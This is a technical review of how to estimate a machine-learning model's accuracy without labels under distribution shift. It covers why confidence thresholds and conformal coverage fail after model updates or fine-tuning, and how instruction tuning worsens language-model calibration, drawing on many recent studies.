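Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, compared their method, FRAP, with nine earlier ones on 18 combinations of dataset and shift. FRAP blends the classifier's probabilities with those of a second model, CLIP, which was trained on a wide variety of captioned images, and scores how closely the classifier agrees with the blend. It then sets a threshold on that score, as ATC does.

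| Method | Average error (points) | Best setting | Worst setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 12.3 | 2.0 | 22.1 |
| Disagreement of two copies | 14.9 | 6.0 | 31.3 |
| ATC (top probability) | 8.5 | 2.5 | 19.5 |
| Best earlier method (COTT) | 6.7 | 1.9 | 13.8 |
| FRAP with CLIP | 6.5 | 2.1 | 12.4 |

COTT measures how far the predicted probabilities would have to move to match a reference mix of classes. No method was best in all 18 settings, and FRAP was best in only six. When Li, Zhao and colleagues replaced CLIP's predictions with random ones, FRAP's average error rose only to 8.1 points, still slightly lower than ATC's. CLIP's predictions therefore explain only part of FRAP's advantage over the older methods.

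These errors can be compared with the error from labelling a small random sample of the new inputs. If a model's accuracy is 80%, checking 100 inputs gives an estimate that is off by about 3 points on average. An average error of 6.5 points is about what checking 25 inputs would give. A hospital that can label even a few dozen inputs may learn more from them than from any method in the table.

The ranking of methods also varies between studies. On handwritten digits, Garg and colleagues found average errors of 14.8 points for average confidence and 2.4 for ATC, while Li, Zhao and colleagues found 2.0 for average confidence and 10.3 for ATC. The second study used a different kind of small network and included versions from several stages of training, which may explain the reversal.

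Confidence misses a common kind of failure, in which a model assigns most of its inputs to a few classes. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, compared 12 measures and found that those combining confidence with the spread of predicted classes generally tracked accuracy best. One of these measures is

entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions

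Suppose a model labels 100 foggy photographs with complete certainty. The measure is 1 bit if the model calls half of them cats and half dogs, but zero if it calls them all cats, although average confidence is 1 in both cases. It is also zero when all 100 photographs do show cats and the model is 100% accurate. Consistent with this, Deng and colleagues found these measures reliable under moderate class imbalance but limited under severe imbalance. The measures also only correlate with accuracy, so converting them into a predicted accuracy requires labelled examples of other shifts.

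*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) reports similar results for radar detectors. Average confidence predicted performance less accurately as the mix of predicted labels changed. A method that compares predictions with the label mix in the training data had errors mostly below 10 points, but it should do worse if the true label mix changes.

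Overall accuracy may also be the wrong thing to predict, because a doctor needs to know the sensitivity for each disease (the share of its cases that the model finds) and the precision (the share of its positive results that are right). *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) estimated both without labels. In tests on artificially shifted CIFAR-10 images, the estimates had an average error of 40 points using plain confidence, 17 using ATC with one threshold and 8.5 using ATC with a separate threshold for each class.

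### Agreement among language models

Without labels, a language model's accuracy is usually estimated from agreement, either among one model's repeated answers or among different models. If two models are each right with probability a, make independent mistakes and never choose the same wrong answer, they agree with probability a², so an agreement rate of 81% implies an accuracy of 90%. But if the models make the same mistakes, they can agree on every question whatever their accuracy.

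*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested how well a model's agreement with itself indicates accuracy. Students in a graduate course asked models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family each question 50 times. The table shows results on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

| Model | Average share of answers agreeing with the majority | Majority answer right |
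|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 76% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, with step-by-step reasoning | 79% | 58% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 48% |

Using agreement as an estimate of accuracy would overstate GPT-4.1's accuracy by 41 points and rank it above GPT-4.1 mini, which was at least as accurate on the same questions. In 77% of cases, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. Within each model, questions with higher agreement had more right answers, but the rank correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59 across all the tests.

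The students wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions. Ding repeated the main comparison with fixed versions on 48 questions, and GPT-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more often than the smaller model's (89% against 82%), although the two models were equally accurate. These models date from 2025, but in an exploratory check of three newer Claude models, the strongest was similarly overconfident.

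Accuracy may be easier to predict for reasoning models. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found that how often a model repeated an answer tracked the answer's correctness across 36 combinations of model and dataset. Its proposed method is trained to predict, from a single answer, how often the model would repeat that answer. Because the training uses agreement and no correct labels, the method cannot correct for mistakes that the model repeats.

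Agreement between different models has also given mixed results. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) had three models infer people's ethnicity from their names in eight settings. The models were more accurate in settings where they agreed more often, with a correlation of 0.94. That makes agreement a good guide to which settings are hard, but the agreement rate can still differ from the accuracy.

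In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models classified why school students were struggling in 100 excerpts from maths tutoring. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models agreed with one another at 0.76 to 0.78, but with the human consensus at only 0.52 to 0.60. The models tended to make the same kinds of mistake. The task was hard for people too, since the two human raters initially agreed at only about 0.59.

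### Why every method needs an assumption

Confidence, disagreement and OOD scores depend only on the models and the inputs, so they cannot reflect a change in the correct labels when the inputs stay the same.

Suppose a filter sorts posts into allowed and banned with 95% accuracy, and the platform then changes its rules so that the correct label flips for a random 20% of posts. Accuracy falls to 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 5%, or 77%. But the posts themselves stay the same, so the filter's average confidence, its agreement with other filters and the distances in its feature space don't change.

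Garg and colleagues prove a general version of this. Even with perfect knowledge of the old data and the new inputs, nobody can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new inputs without assuming how the new labels depend on them. This affects even ordinary shifts, because different shifts can produce exactly the same inputs.

For example, suppose half of a hospital's patients are ill, and a symptom occurs in 80% of the ill and 10% of the healthy. A model that predicts illness whenever it sees the symptom is right 85% of the time. Later, the share of patients with the symptom falls from 45% to 17%. Two explanations fit:

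- The disease has become rarer but causes the symptom as often as before. Then 10% of patients are ill, and accuracy is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 90%, or 89%.
- The mix of patients has changed, but a patient with or without the symptom is as likely to be ill as before. Those with the symptom are ill 88.9% of the time and those without it are healthy 81.8% of the time, so accuracy is 0.17 × 88.9% + 0.83 × 81.8%, or 83%.

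The unlabelled records are identical under both explanations, but accuracy has risen under one and fallen under the other. A model calibrated on the old data has an average confidence of 83%, so using average confidence to predict accuracy implicitly assumes that the mix of patients has changed.

Label-free methods commonly assume that the relation between inputs and labels stays the same, according to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026). This assumption can fail even if nobody changes the labelling rules, because something outside the input may affect the label. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that shifts in variables missing from the text can make estimates of a language model's performance too optimistic. For instance, a model that uses doctors' notes to predict which patients will return to hospital can't detect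 that a new hospital sends people home earlier if the notes don't mention it.

| Method | Shifts it can detect | Shifts it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence, ATC | Blur, noise and other changes that make the model less sure | New classes or new kinds of a known class on which the model is confident |
| Agreement between models | Changes that make the models' answers diverge | Changes that lead the models to the same mistakes |
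| Spread of predicted classes | Collapse onto a few classes | Changes that keep the mix of predictions the same; it also mistakes a real change in class frequencies for a collapse |
| Reweighting labelled cases | A new mix of familiar inputs | Inputs unlike any labelled case |
| OOD scores | Inputs with unusual features | New inputs whose features look familiar |

None of them can detect a changed relation between inputs and labels when the inputs stay the same.

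Another weakness of OOD scores as estimates of accuracy is that unfamiliar data can be easy or hard to predict. Dale, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Active Learning Fails*, trained networks to predict the formation energy of materials, leaving out every material that contained a certain element. When the missing element was iron, the average error rose from 0.037 on familiar materials to 0.064 on those with iron. When it was fluorine, the error rose from 0.036 to 1.091, about thirtyfold. Both groups were out-of-distribution in the same sense. *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (2026) similarly found that, for models that look for security flaws in code, moving to a new software project harmed reliability far more than expected from its distance from the training data.

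### Finding the individual mistakes

Even if its overall accuracy is unknown, a system could identify its likely mistakes and refer them to a person. Researchers call this failure detection. *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) notes that the task originally covered only familiar inputs but now also includes shifted ones. An OOD detector should reject inputs from new classes and accept those from known ones, while a failure detector should reject wrong answers and accept right ones, wherever the input came from.

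Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, ran the first broad comparison of scores from both fields. They averaged the error rate among accepted answers over all thresholds, so lower is better. The table shows their results for a vision transformer.

| Test images | Maximum softmax probability | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Wildlife photographs, familiar cameras | 8.6% | 18.8% |
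| New kinds of known classes (BREEDS) | 10.5% | 15.9% |
| Distorted CIFAR-100 images | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| CIFAR-100 mixed with new classes from Tiny ImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| House numbers mixed with digits left out of training | 14.7% | 12.4% |

Softmax confidence, sometimes averaged over runs with dropout, was best or close to best in every test except those with new classes. The more elaborate scores did better mainly when the images were clearly unlike the training images. In the tests with new classes, Jaeger and colleagues removed the familiar images that the network had misclassified, so the results didn't reflect the main weakness of OOD scores, which is that they often fail to flag such errors.

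They also found that many systems compute softmax confidence with too little numerical precision. 32-bit arithmetic rounds many high probabilities to exactly 1, which creates ties. On CIFAR-10, switching to 64-bit numbers raised the transformer's AUROC for separating right from wrong answers from 0.86 to 0.95. Comparisons that omit this step may make a newer score look better than it is.

### Why a good detector of foreign inputs can miss errors

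As a hypothetical example, a classifier uses two features to tell cats from dogs. Cats are centred on (−2, 0) and dogs on (2, 0), and both features have a standard deviation of 1 within each class. Only the first feature separates the classes.

| Input | Confidence in "dog" | Distance from the centre for dogs |
|---|---|---|
| A, at (0.1, 0) | 0.60 | 1.9 |
| B, at (2, 5) | 0.9997 | 5 |

The classifier is wrong on 40% of familiar inputs like A, and softmax confidence flags A. A distance score accepts it, because about one dog in six lies farther from the centre. Almost no dog would be as far out as B, so the distance score flags B, while softmax confidence accepts it. Flagging B catches an error if B is an airplane, but rejects a right answer if B is a dog in an odd costume.

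*Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods tuned for OOD detection were generally worse at finding errors. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) confirmed this by testing 19 existing scores on distorted and unusual versions of ImageNet. The table gives the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers for three networks.

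| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Energy | 0.774 | 0.760 | 0.675 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.684 |
| Trust score | 0.826 | 0.836 | 0.807 |
| CANARY (Shin and Kim's method) | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.841 |

Shin and Kim argue that adding a feature-based score to softmax confidence helps so little because such scores mostly measure how well the input fits one class rather than another, which the softmax probabilities already reflect. CANARY removes the main directions of variation from the features. In what remains, it measures the distance to correctly classified training examples of the predicted class, and combines this distance with softmax confidence.

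The combination matched or beat softmax confidence in 382 of 385 tests and was not noticeably worse in the other three. But the average gain in AUROC was only 0.001 to 0.009 on these three networks, and it was largest where softmax confidence performed worst. CANARY can't detect an input that looks entirely typical of the wrong class, because neither the confidence nor the remaining features are unusual.

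Uncertainty estimates from ensembles have a similar limit in the materials study. Dale and colleagues repeatedly added the most uncertain unfamiliar materials to the training data, expecting the model to predict these least accurately. After the estimates were recalibrated on familiar materials, this generally worked no better than adding materials at random, and recalibration sometimes made the estimates for unfamiliar materials worse.

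## Why does a threshold set on the old model fail on the new one?

A threshold turns a confidence score into a decision, so its effect depends on how each model produces its scores. Suppose a company tests two versions of a model on the same 1,000 labelled cases. The company sends out answers with a confidence above 0.9 without review, and people check the rest.

| Version | Confidence | Cases | Right | Accuracy | Reviewed |
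|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 600 | 570 | 95% | No |
| A | 0.75 | 300 | 225 | 75% | Yes |
| A | 0.55 | 100 | 55 | 55% | Yes |
| B | 0.99 | 800 | 744 | 93% | No |
| B | 0.80 | 200 | 136 | 68% | Yes |

Accuracy rises from 85% in version A to 88% in version B. B gets 60 cases right that A got wrong, and 30 wrong that A got right (negative flips). But the number of errors that go out without review rises from 30 to 56, because more answers pass the threshold and a larger share of them are wrong.

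Version B is also overconfident, with an ECE of 0.072 against zero for A. Recalibration would fix the overconfidence but would not reduce the unreviewed errors, because lowering the score from 0.99 to 0.93 still leaves those 800 cases above 0.9. A higher threshold can't pick out the safest 600 of them either, since they all have the same score. B's ranking is worse, with an AUROC of 0.69 for separating right from wrong answers, compared with 0.76 for A.

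If an unreviewed error costs as much as ten reviews, 0.9 is the correct threshold for a calibrated model. Assuming reviewers catch every error they see, version A costs the equivalent of 700 reviews (400 reviews plus 30 unreviewed errors). Version B is more accurate but worse for this use, because it costs the equivalent of 760 reviews.

### What can change in a score

Whether a new threshold is enough depends on what the update did to the scores. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, distinguish three kinds of change. They studied language models that act as judges, scoring research proposals so that software can keep the best ones. They write a judge's score for proposal x as

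s(x) = g(w · z(x) + b)

Here z(x) lists the judge's assessments of qualities such as soundness and novelty, w gives the weight of each quality, b adds the same constant to every weighted total, and g is an increasing function that turns the result into a score.

If only b changes, all the scores move but the proposals keep their order, so recalibration can repair the threshold. If w changes, some proposals change order, and adjusting the scores cannot restore it. If g becomes flat, different proposals get the same score, so no threshold can separate them.

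The researchers gave the same proposals and prompts to successive versions of three open-weight models. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation, mostly because of a change in b. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so no single shift can undo the change. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score, although its written comments still differed between proposals. Its scores did not collapse in this way when it judged computer code.

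After these updates, between 37% and 59% of the top-30% list changed. Some of that is noise, since the list also changes when the same version scores everything a second time. On top of that noise, the version change added 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

Commercial models also shift between versions. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, and the two disagreed in 33% of cases on whether a proposal passed the threshold. Recalibrating on 48 other proposals reduced the disagreement to 19%.

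Two updates can change final decisions in similar ways for different reasons. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) examined language models that review scientific papers, comparing each model's ratings with the percentile at which it placed each paper. Claude Opus 4.6 rated a paper 3 instead of 2 if it placed the paper above the 42nd percentile, while the cut-off for later Opus versions was between the 52nd and 58th. Two Gemini versions had almost the same cut-off, at the 60th and 62nd percentiles, but the newer one placed the median paper at the 56.5th percentile instead of the 75th.

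Even the formula for confidence can change. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026) compares Laya and Jev, two models that choose among options supplied by the caller and return a probability for each. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.9 and splits the rest equally among the other three. Jev's formula rescales the top probability so that an even split across all four options becomes zero, which gives a confidence of 0.87. The value Laya labels "confidence" is based on entropy and would be 0.69. A company that switched from Jev to Laya and kept a threshold of 0.8 would start reviewing this answer, even though the probabilities were identical.

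### Coverage lost during fine-tuning

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Continual Calibration*, measured how quickly conformal thresholds go stale as language models learn new tasks. The conformal guarantee requires a fixed score function, and fine-tuning changes it. They used five models from the Pythia, Llama 3 and Mistral families, with 410 million to 8 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each on eight sequences of tasks:

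- Two sequences rotated through the tasks in GLUE and SuperGLUE, two standard collections of language-understanding tests.
- Three went from general questions to legal questions, medical questions or programming.
- One used exam questions of increasing difficulty.
- One used news articles on changing topics.
- One mixed several of these changes.

The researchers kept the original threshold for 90% coverage and measured how far coverage had fallen by the end of each sequence. They left programming out of the averages because writing code has no fixed list of possible answers. Over the other seven sequences, coverage fell by an average of 20.6 percentage points and accuracy by 5.4. They report that coverage fell about 3.4 times as much as accuracy on average, although dividing these two averages gives 3.8. The largest gap was for Llama-3 8B on GLUE, where coverage fell from 92% to 61% while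 accuracy stayed within three points of its starting value.

Methods that keep a model from forgetting old tasks did not keep the threshold reliable. The researchers tried ten of them with Llama-3 8B on the mixed sequence. The method that best preserved accuracy kept training the model on a 5% sample of the old examples. It reduced the accuracy loss from 8.3 points to 1.7, but coverage still fell by 22.8 points.

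The paper's detailed example is less convincing. After Pythia-1.4B learned to classify the sentiment of film reviews, its coverage fell from 87% to 34% on MNLI, a three-label task of classifying how two sentences are related. Its accuracy on MNLI changed by only two points, but it had started at 30%, about what guessing would give. The model's accuracy was also at or below chance on two other tasks, QNLI (39%) and RTE (49%), which have two labels each.

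Flat accuracy shows little if the model could never do the task. A model that spreads its probability over all three labels produces large prediction sets, which usually include the right label. If training on another task makes the model strongly favour one label, the sets shrink to that label and coverage falls to about a third. This is probably what happened on MNLI. The old threshold did fail, but the example doesn't show a competent model becoming overconfident.

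The example also conflicts with the averages. Mean coverage over the six GLUE tasks was back to 93% by the end of that run, but in the main results the same model and sequence have a final loss of 15 points. The main results average three runs, but Shihab and colleagues say coverage loss typically differs by only one to three points between runs. The size of the effect therefore needs confirmation, although a changed score function certainly voids the guarantee.

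### Separating model change from data change

When an updated model meets new inputs, both the model and the data may have changed. Shihab and colleagues separate the two by adding an intermediate step, in which the new model scores the old data. Writing C for coverage at the old threshold,

coverage lost = [C(old model, old data) − C(new model, old data)] + [C(new model, old data) − C(new model, new data)]

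Suppose coverage was 90% with the old model, falls to 78% when the new model scores the same cases, and falls to 74% when it scores today's cases. The model change then accounts for 12 points of the loss and the data change for 4. A team that has kept its old labelled cases can measure the loss from the model change before it releases the update.

In the GLUE experiment with Pythia-1.4B, changes in accuracy explained only 18% of the variation in coverage loss, while the largest gap between the old and new distributions of scores explained 89%. The second figure is high partly because coverage at a fixed threshold is one point on the distribution, so it can't change by more than the largest gap.

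### Refitting the threshold

The remedy is to refit the threshold using the new model's scores. Shihab and colleagues keep 200 labelled cases from each task out of training and use them to refit a separate threshold for each task after every update. The table compares this with other approaches for Llama-3 8B on the mixed sequence.

| Approach after the update | Coverage lost (points) |
|---|---|
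| Keep the old threshold | 33.1 |
| Fit one threshold on the latest task | 12.8 |
| Fit a temperature for each task | 11.4 |
| Fit one threshold on all tasks pooled | 5.6 |
| Fit a threshold for each task, 200 cases each | 1.8 |
| Fit a threshold for each task, 1,000 new cases each | 1.1 |

Pooling recovers most of the loss but guarantees coverage only on average across the tasks, so coverage on some tasks can still fall short. The 1.8-point loss that remains with separate thresholds is close to what chance would produce, since coverage has a standard deviation of about 2 points when a team calibrates on 200 cases.

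Refitting a threshold does not change the model's answers, so it cannot restore lost accuracy. The paper is inconsistent on this point. One table gives an accuracy loss of 8 points both before and after refitting, but another gives a loss of only 1.9 points with refitting.

The method needs labels for every old task, and it must be told which task a new input belongs to. Software that uses one prompt for contracts and another for medical records has that information, but a general chatbot does not. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tried to infer the source of each input from its distance to known examples in the model's feature space, and then applied the threshold for that source. Choosing thresholds this way made little difference to the results.

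For image classifiers that learn new classes in stages, *MT-CC* (2026) also refits the temperature on held-out data after each new group of classes, and *T-CIL* (2025) does so with 100 images from each new group.

### A new threshold can be too optimistic

Suppose a company promises that 95% of its unreviewed answers are right. It tries many thresholds on the new model's calibration cases and picks the lowest one that reaches 95%, with 190 of 200 answers right. A model with a true accuracy of 93% would do at least this well by chance about one time in six, and trying many thresholds makes such a lucky result more likely.

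Brom and Weigang tested this rule in 190 settings where the calibration and test cases came from the same source, and its guarantee failed in 147 of them. The guarantee held in all 190 with a more cautious procedure called Learn then Test, which starts with the strictest threshold and lowers it only as long as a statistical bound on the error rate stays below the target.

For the company's promise, a bound with 90% confidence would allow at most 5 mistakes among 200 answers, instead of 10, so people would have to review more cases. The bound protects only against bad luck in the calibration sample. When Brom and Weigang collected new questions and queried the models again, error rates under Learn then Test exceeded the promised limit in two of six cases.

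They also compared ways of responding to data that change over time. A rule for deciding when to retrain the model failed the criterion they had set in advance. When the change had not harmed the model, the rule avoided needless retraining but used about as many resources as recalibration alone. When the change had harmed the model, resetting the threshold in every time window met the guarantee more often, but this evidence is weaker because it comes from an exploratory analysis.

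Saeed and colleagues combine cautious thresholds with a test of each update. Their system accepts a newly fine-tuned model only if it gets significantly more held-out cases right and loses no more than five points of accuracy on older data. It then sets new thresholds with Learn then Test. For a model with 600 million parameters, this gave higher final accuracy than five simpler ways of updating. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the cautious test left accuracy 0.4 to 1.4 points below that of the simpler methods.

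### Giving scores a fixed false-alarm rate

Refitting is harder when many customers have built their own thresholds on one model's scores. This is common in fraud and attack detection, where developers retrain often because attackers keep changing their methods. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) proposes that every published score stand for a fixed false-alarm rate, the share of harmless cases that score at least that high.

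| Published score | Harmless cases at or above it |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.3 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 0.01% |

After each retraining, the developer runs a large set of harmless cases through the new model, sorts their raw scores and uses them to build a new conversion from raw scores to reported scores. If one harmless case in a thousand scored above 0.62 on the old model and above 0.88 on the new one, the old model's 0.62 and the new model's 0.88 both convert to 0.5. A customer who blocks everything above 0.5 can keep that rule after the update.

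This requires no examples of attacks, which are scarce and soon out of date, but it does require many harmless cases. If the false-alarm rate is p and there are n harmless cases, the 95% margin of error is about 2√(p/n). Setting this equal to r·p, where r is the acceptable relative error, gives

n ≈ 4/(r²p)

A developer needs 64,000 harmless cases (4/(0.0625 × 0.001)) to measure a rate of 0.1% to within a quarter of its value, and 400,000 to measure it to within a tenth.

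Berlin tested the method on a public collection of 284,807 card transactions, 492 of them fraudulent. He fitted the conversion for one simple detector on 59,706 legitimate transactions and checked it on 139,315 others. At the score meant to correspond to a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the measured rate was 0.1005%. At the score for 0.01%, it was 0.0093%, but that figure is based on 13 false alarms, and the true rate could plausibly be from 0.005% to 0.016%.

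The test used one detector on one dataset, with no sequence of retrained models, so it shows only that the conversion works for a single version. A threshold should keep the same false-alarm rate across versions if developers refit the conversion each time and harmless traffic stays the same. If customers start to behave differently, every threshold's false-alarm rate changes even though the model hasn't.

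Holding the false-alarm rate fixed does not determine how many attacks the new version catches, so Berlin treats that as a separate check before release. His detector caught 83% of the fraud at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, but its scores would look just as stable after an update that caught only 60%.

A shared threshold can also hide losses for part of the population. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) studied updates to a model that puts the patients most likely to be admitted to hospital on an alert list. In one experiment, a model updated with additional data caught 38.4% of the patients later admitted, compared with 35.9% for a model retrained in the ordinary way. But patients without laboratory results fell behind those who had them on the list.

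The researchers then set separate thresholds so that patients without laboratory results had the same share of the list as after ordinary retraining. This brought the catch rate for those patients to 18.7%, almost the same as after retraining, and the list still caught 38.1% of admitted patients overall. The catch rate for Black patients recovered only partly, rising from 3.9% with the plain update to 11.7%, compared with 14.2% after retraining.

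### Out-of-distribution detection as a model learns new classes

An update can change which inputs an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector should reject. After a cat-and-dog classifier learns to recognize airplanes, the detector should accept airplanes as well as cats and dogs, and still reject everything else.

In *OpenCIL*, Miao, Pang and colleagues (2024) combined 15 out-of-distribution detectors with four methods for teaching a classifier new classes in stages. They taught the classifiers CIFAR-100 ten classes at a time and ImageNet a hundred at a time, and measured detection after every stage. Averaged over detectors and stages, each learning method's AUROC was between 0.69 and 0.75 on CIFAR-100 and between 0.66 and 0.69 on ImageNet.

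As the classifiers learned more, their confidence on images of old classes fell, sometimes below their confidence on foreign images, so detectors flagged some of these images as foreign. The classifiers also increasingly assigned foreign images to the newest classes with high confidence. Detection got worse quickly in the first few stages and then levelled off, while classification accuracy kept falling.

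Miao and colleagues tried to correct both errors by training an extra classifier on blended images. Blends of two new classes stood in for foreign images, and blends of old and new classes provided more examples of the old ones. This gave the best average AUROC for all four learning methods on both datasets, but the highest average was only 0.77.

Out-of-distribution detection can get worse even when a classifier still identifies its old classes accurately. *TOOD* (ElAraby, Nashed and Paull, 2026) followed a network that learned CIFAR-10 two classes at a time. Its accuracy on the first two classes stayed high, but the energy score's AUROC for separating them from out-of-distribution images fell by 35 percentage points. The average energy score for the first two classes fell from about 18 to 6, while out-of-distribution images scored about 6 to 8. A threshold of 12 would have separated the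 two groups well after the first stage, but by the last stage it would have flagged most images of the first two classes as out-of-distribution.

Such a drop need not reduce accuracy, because accuracy depends only on which logit is largest, while the energy score also depends on the logits' overall size. Methods that retrain on stored old images preserve the order of the logits but do not ensure that the logits stay large.

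Distance-based detectors have a different problem, because new classes fill the space between the old ones. Over the five stages, the median distance from a foreign image to the nearest familiar image fell by 28%, from 2.20 to 1.59, although the features of the old classes hardly moved.

ElAraby and colleagues correct the energy scores by calculating one for each group of classes learned together:

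Eₜ(x) = log Σ exp(zₖ), summed over the classes k in group t

They then shift each group's scores so that its own stored images average the same as the newest group's, and use each image's highest shifted score. Suppose the average is 6 for an old group and 18 for the newest, so the old group's scores go up by 12. An image from the old group that scores 6 for that group and 3 for the newest ends up with 18. A foreign image that scores 1 for the old group and 7 for the newest ends up with 13. Before the correction, the foreign image looked more familiar because its highest score was 7, against 6 for the image from the old group.

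Recalibrating the overall energy score could not achieve this, because the images would stay in the same order. The correction needs stored images from each group, but a few dozen are enough. It can be applied to a new image without knowing which group that image belongs to.

The table gives AUROCs for the energy score, averaged over all stages, with four methods of learning new classes.

| Learning method | CIFAR-10, original | CIFAR-10, corrected | ImageNet, original | ImageNet, corrected |
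|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 0.659 | 0.665 | – | – |
| BiC | 0.672 | 0.716 | 0.592 | 0.652 |
| DER | 0.612 | 0.693 | 0.702 | 0.714 |
| WA | 0.781 | 0.783 | 0.701 | 0.657 |

The correction helped most where the logits for old classes had shrunk most. On ImageNet, it made detection worse for WA, a method that already rescales the weights for old and new classes, although the ImageNet results come from a single run. A similar correction to distance scores slightly reduced AUROC, because shifting scores can't restore space that new classes have filled.

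Fine-tuning can also affect detection when the classes stay the same, as it did with DINOv2. ElAraby and colleagues cite research on image-text models in which the effect depended strongly on the detection score and the fine-tuning method.

Another option is to stop changing the features. Kaymak, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning After Model Deployment*, freeze a large pretrained image model and represent each class by the average of its features. When a person labels an image of a new class, the system updates only that class's average:

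μ ← (nμ + z)/(n + 1)

where μ is the current average, n the number of images seen so far and z the new image's features. Detection uses the Mahalanobis distance with a matrix of variances that also stays fixed, so learning a new class leaves the distances to all the older ones unchanged.

The effect of a threshold on the distance to the nearest class changes as classes are added, because each new class can only shorten that distance or leave it unchanged. The detector will therefore flag fewer familiar images over time, but it will also accept more unfamiliar ones.

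## What does further training do to a language model's calibration?

Pretraining tends to give a language model calibrated probabilities, and later training before release often makes them too high. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text, which produces a base model. Instruction tuning then trains the base model to behave like an assistant, using example conversations and often people's preferences between answers. Developers of reasoning models add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training makes rewarded responses more likely.

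### Why pretraining calibrates

Pretraining minimises log loss, a proper scoring rule. Suppose a base model chooses between two answers and gives its favourite a probability of 0.7 on questions where that answer is right 60% of the time. Its average loss on them is

−0.6 log 0.7 − 0.4 log 0.3 = 0.696

If the model lowered the probability to 0.6, the loss would fall to 0.673. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, so it should remove a simple error like this one.

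The image networks that Guo and colleagues studied in 2017 became overconfident despite minimising log loss, but they were trained on the same images many times. A language model is trained on most of its pretraining text only once or a few times, which probably protects it from the same overconfidence.

Calibration on single tokens doesn't guarantee calibration on whole answers. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured the latter in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* by sampling 50 answers to each question, grouping them by meaning and using the largest group's share as the confidence. They prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of these confidences would lower its loss. They assume that pretraining finds such adjustments. This is most plausible when the model can predict the distribution of its answers before writing the first token, because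 it has to start adjusting at that token.

In more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, and the more accurate ones were no better calibrated than the rest. When base models reasoned step by step about maths problems, they became underconfident. On school-level problems, the most common answer was almost always right, even though many of the 50 attempts at each problem gave a different one. The theory had predicted poor calibration here, since a model usually can't predict its answer before working through the problem.

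### Before and after instruction tuning

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) includes an early comparison of calibration before and after post-training. It plots the probability GPT-4 gave to answer options against how often options with that probability were right, using part of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The pretrained model was highly calibrated, but calibration was significantly worse after post-training. The two versions were about equally accurate on average on multiple-choice exams, so the model had not simply lost knowledge.

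Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) repeated the comparison on MMLU with six newer models in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They also tested whether the chat format, which marks the user's and the assistant's turns, is responsible. They calculated ECE over all four options of each question, not only the chosen one.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned (chat format) | ECE, base | ECE, tuned (plain prompt) | ECE, tuned (chat format) |
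|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 69% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 79% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% | 73% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% | 83% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% | 58% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% | 74% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Tuning raised expected calibration error by an average of 0.13, and the chat format added another 0.03. All six models became more accurate but less well calibrated.

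The gap was wider on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the test. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports that the ECE of Gemma 3 27B rose from 0.04 to 0.48 with tuning, while its accuracy slipped from 49% to 48%. If the tuned model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 96%. The smallest tuned Gemma had a higher ECE, 0.66, and an accuracy of 14%, which on the same assumption implies an average confidence of about 80%. The larger model was therefore more confident, but its ECE was lower because it got more answers right.

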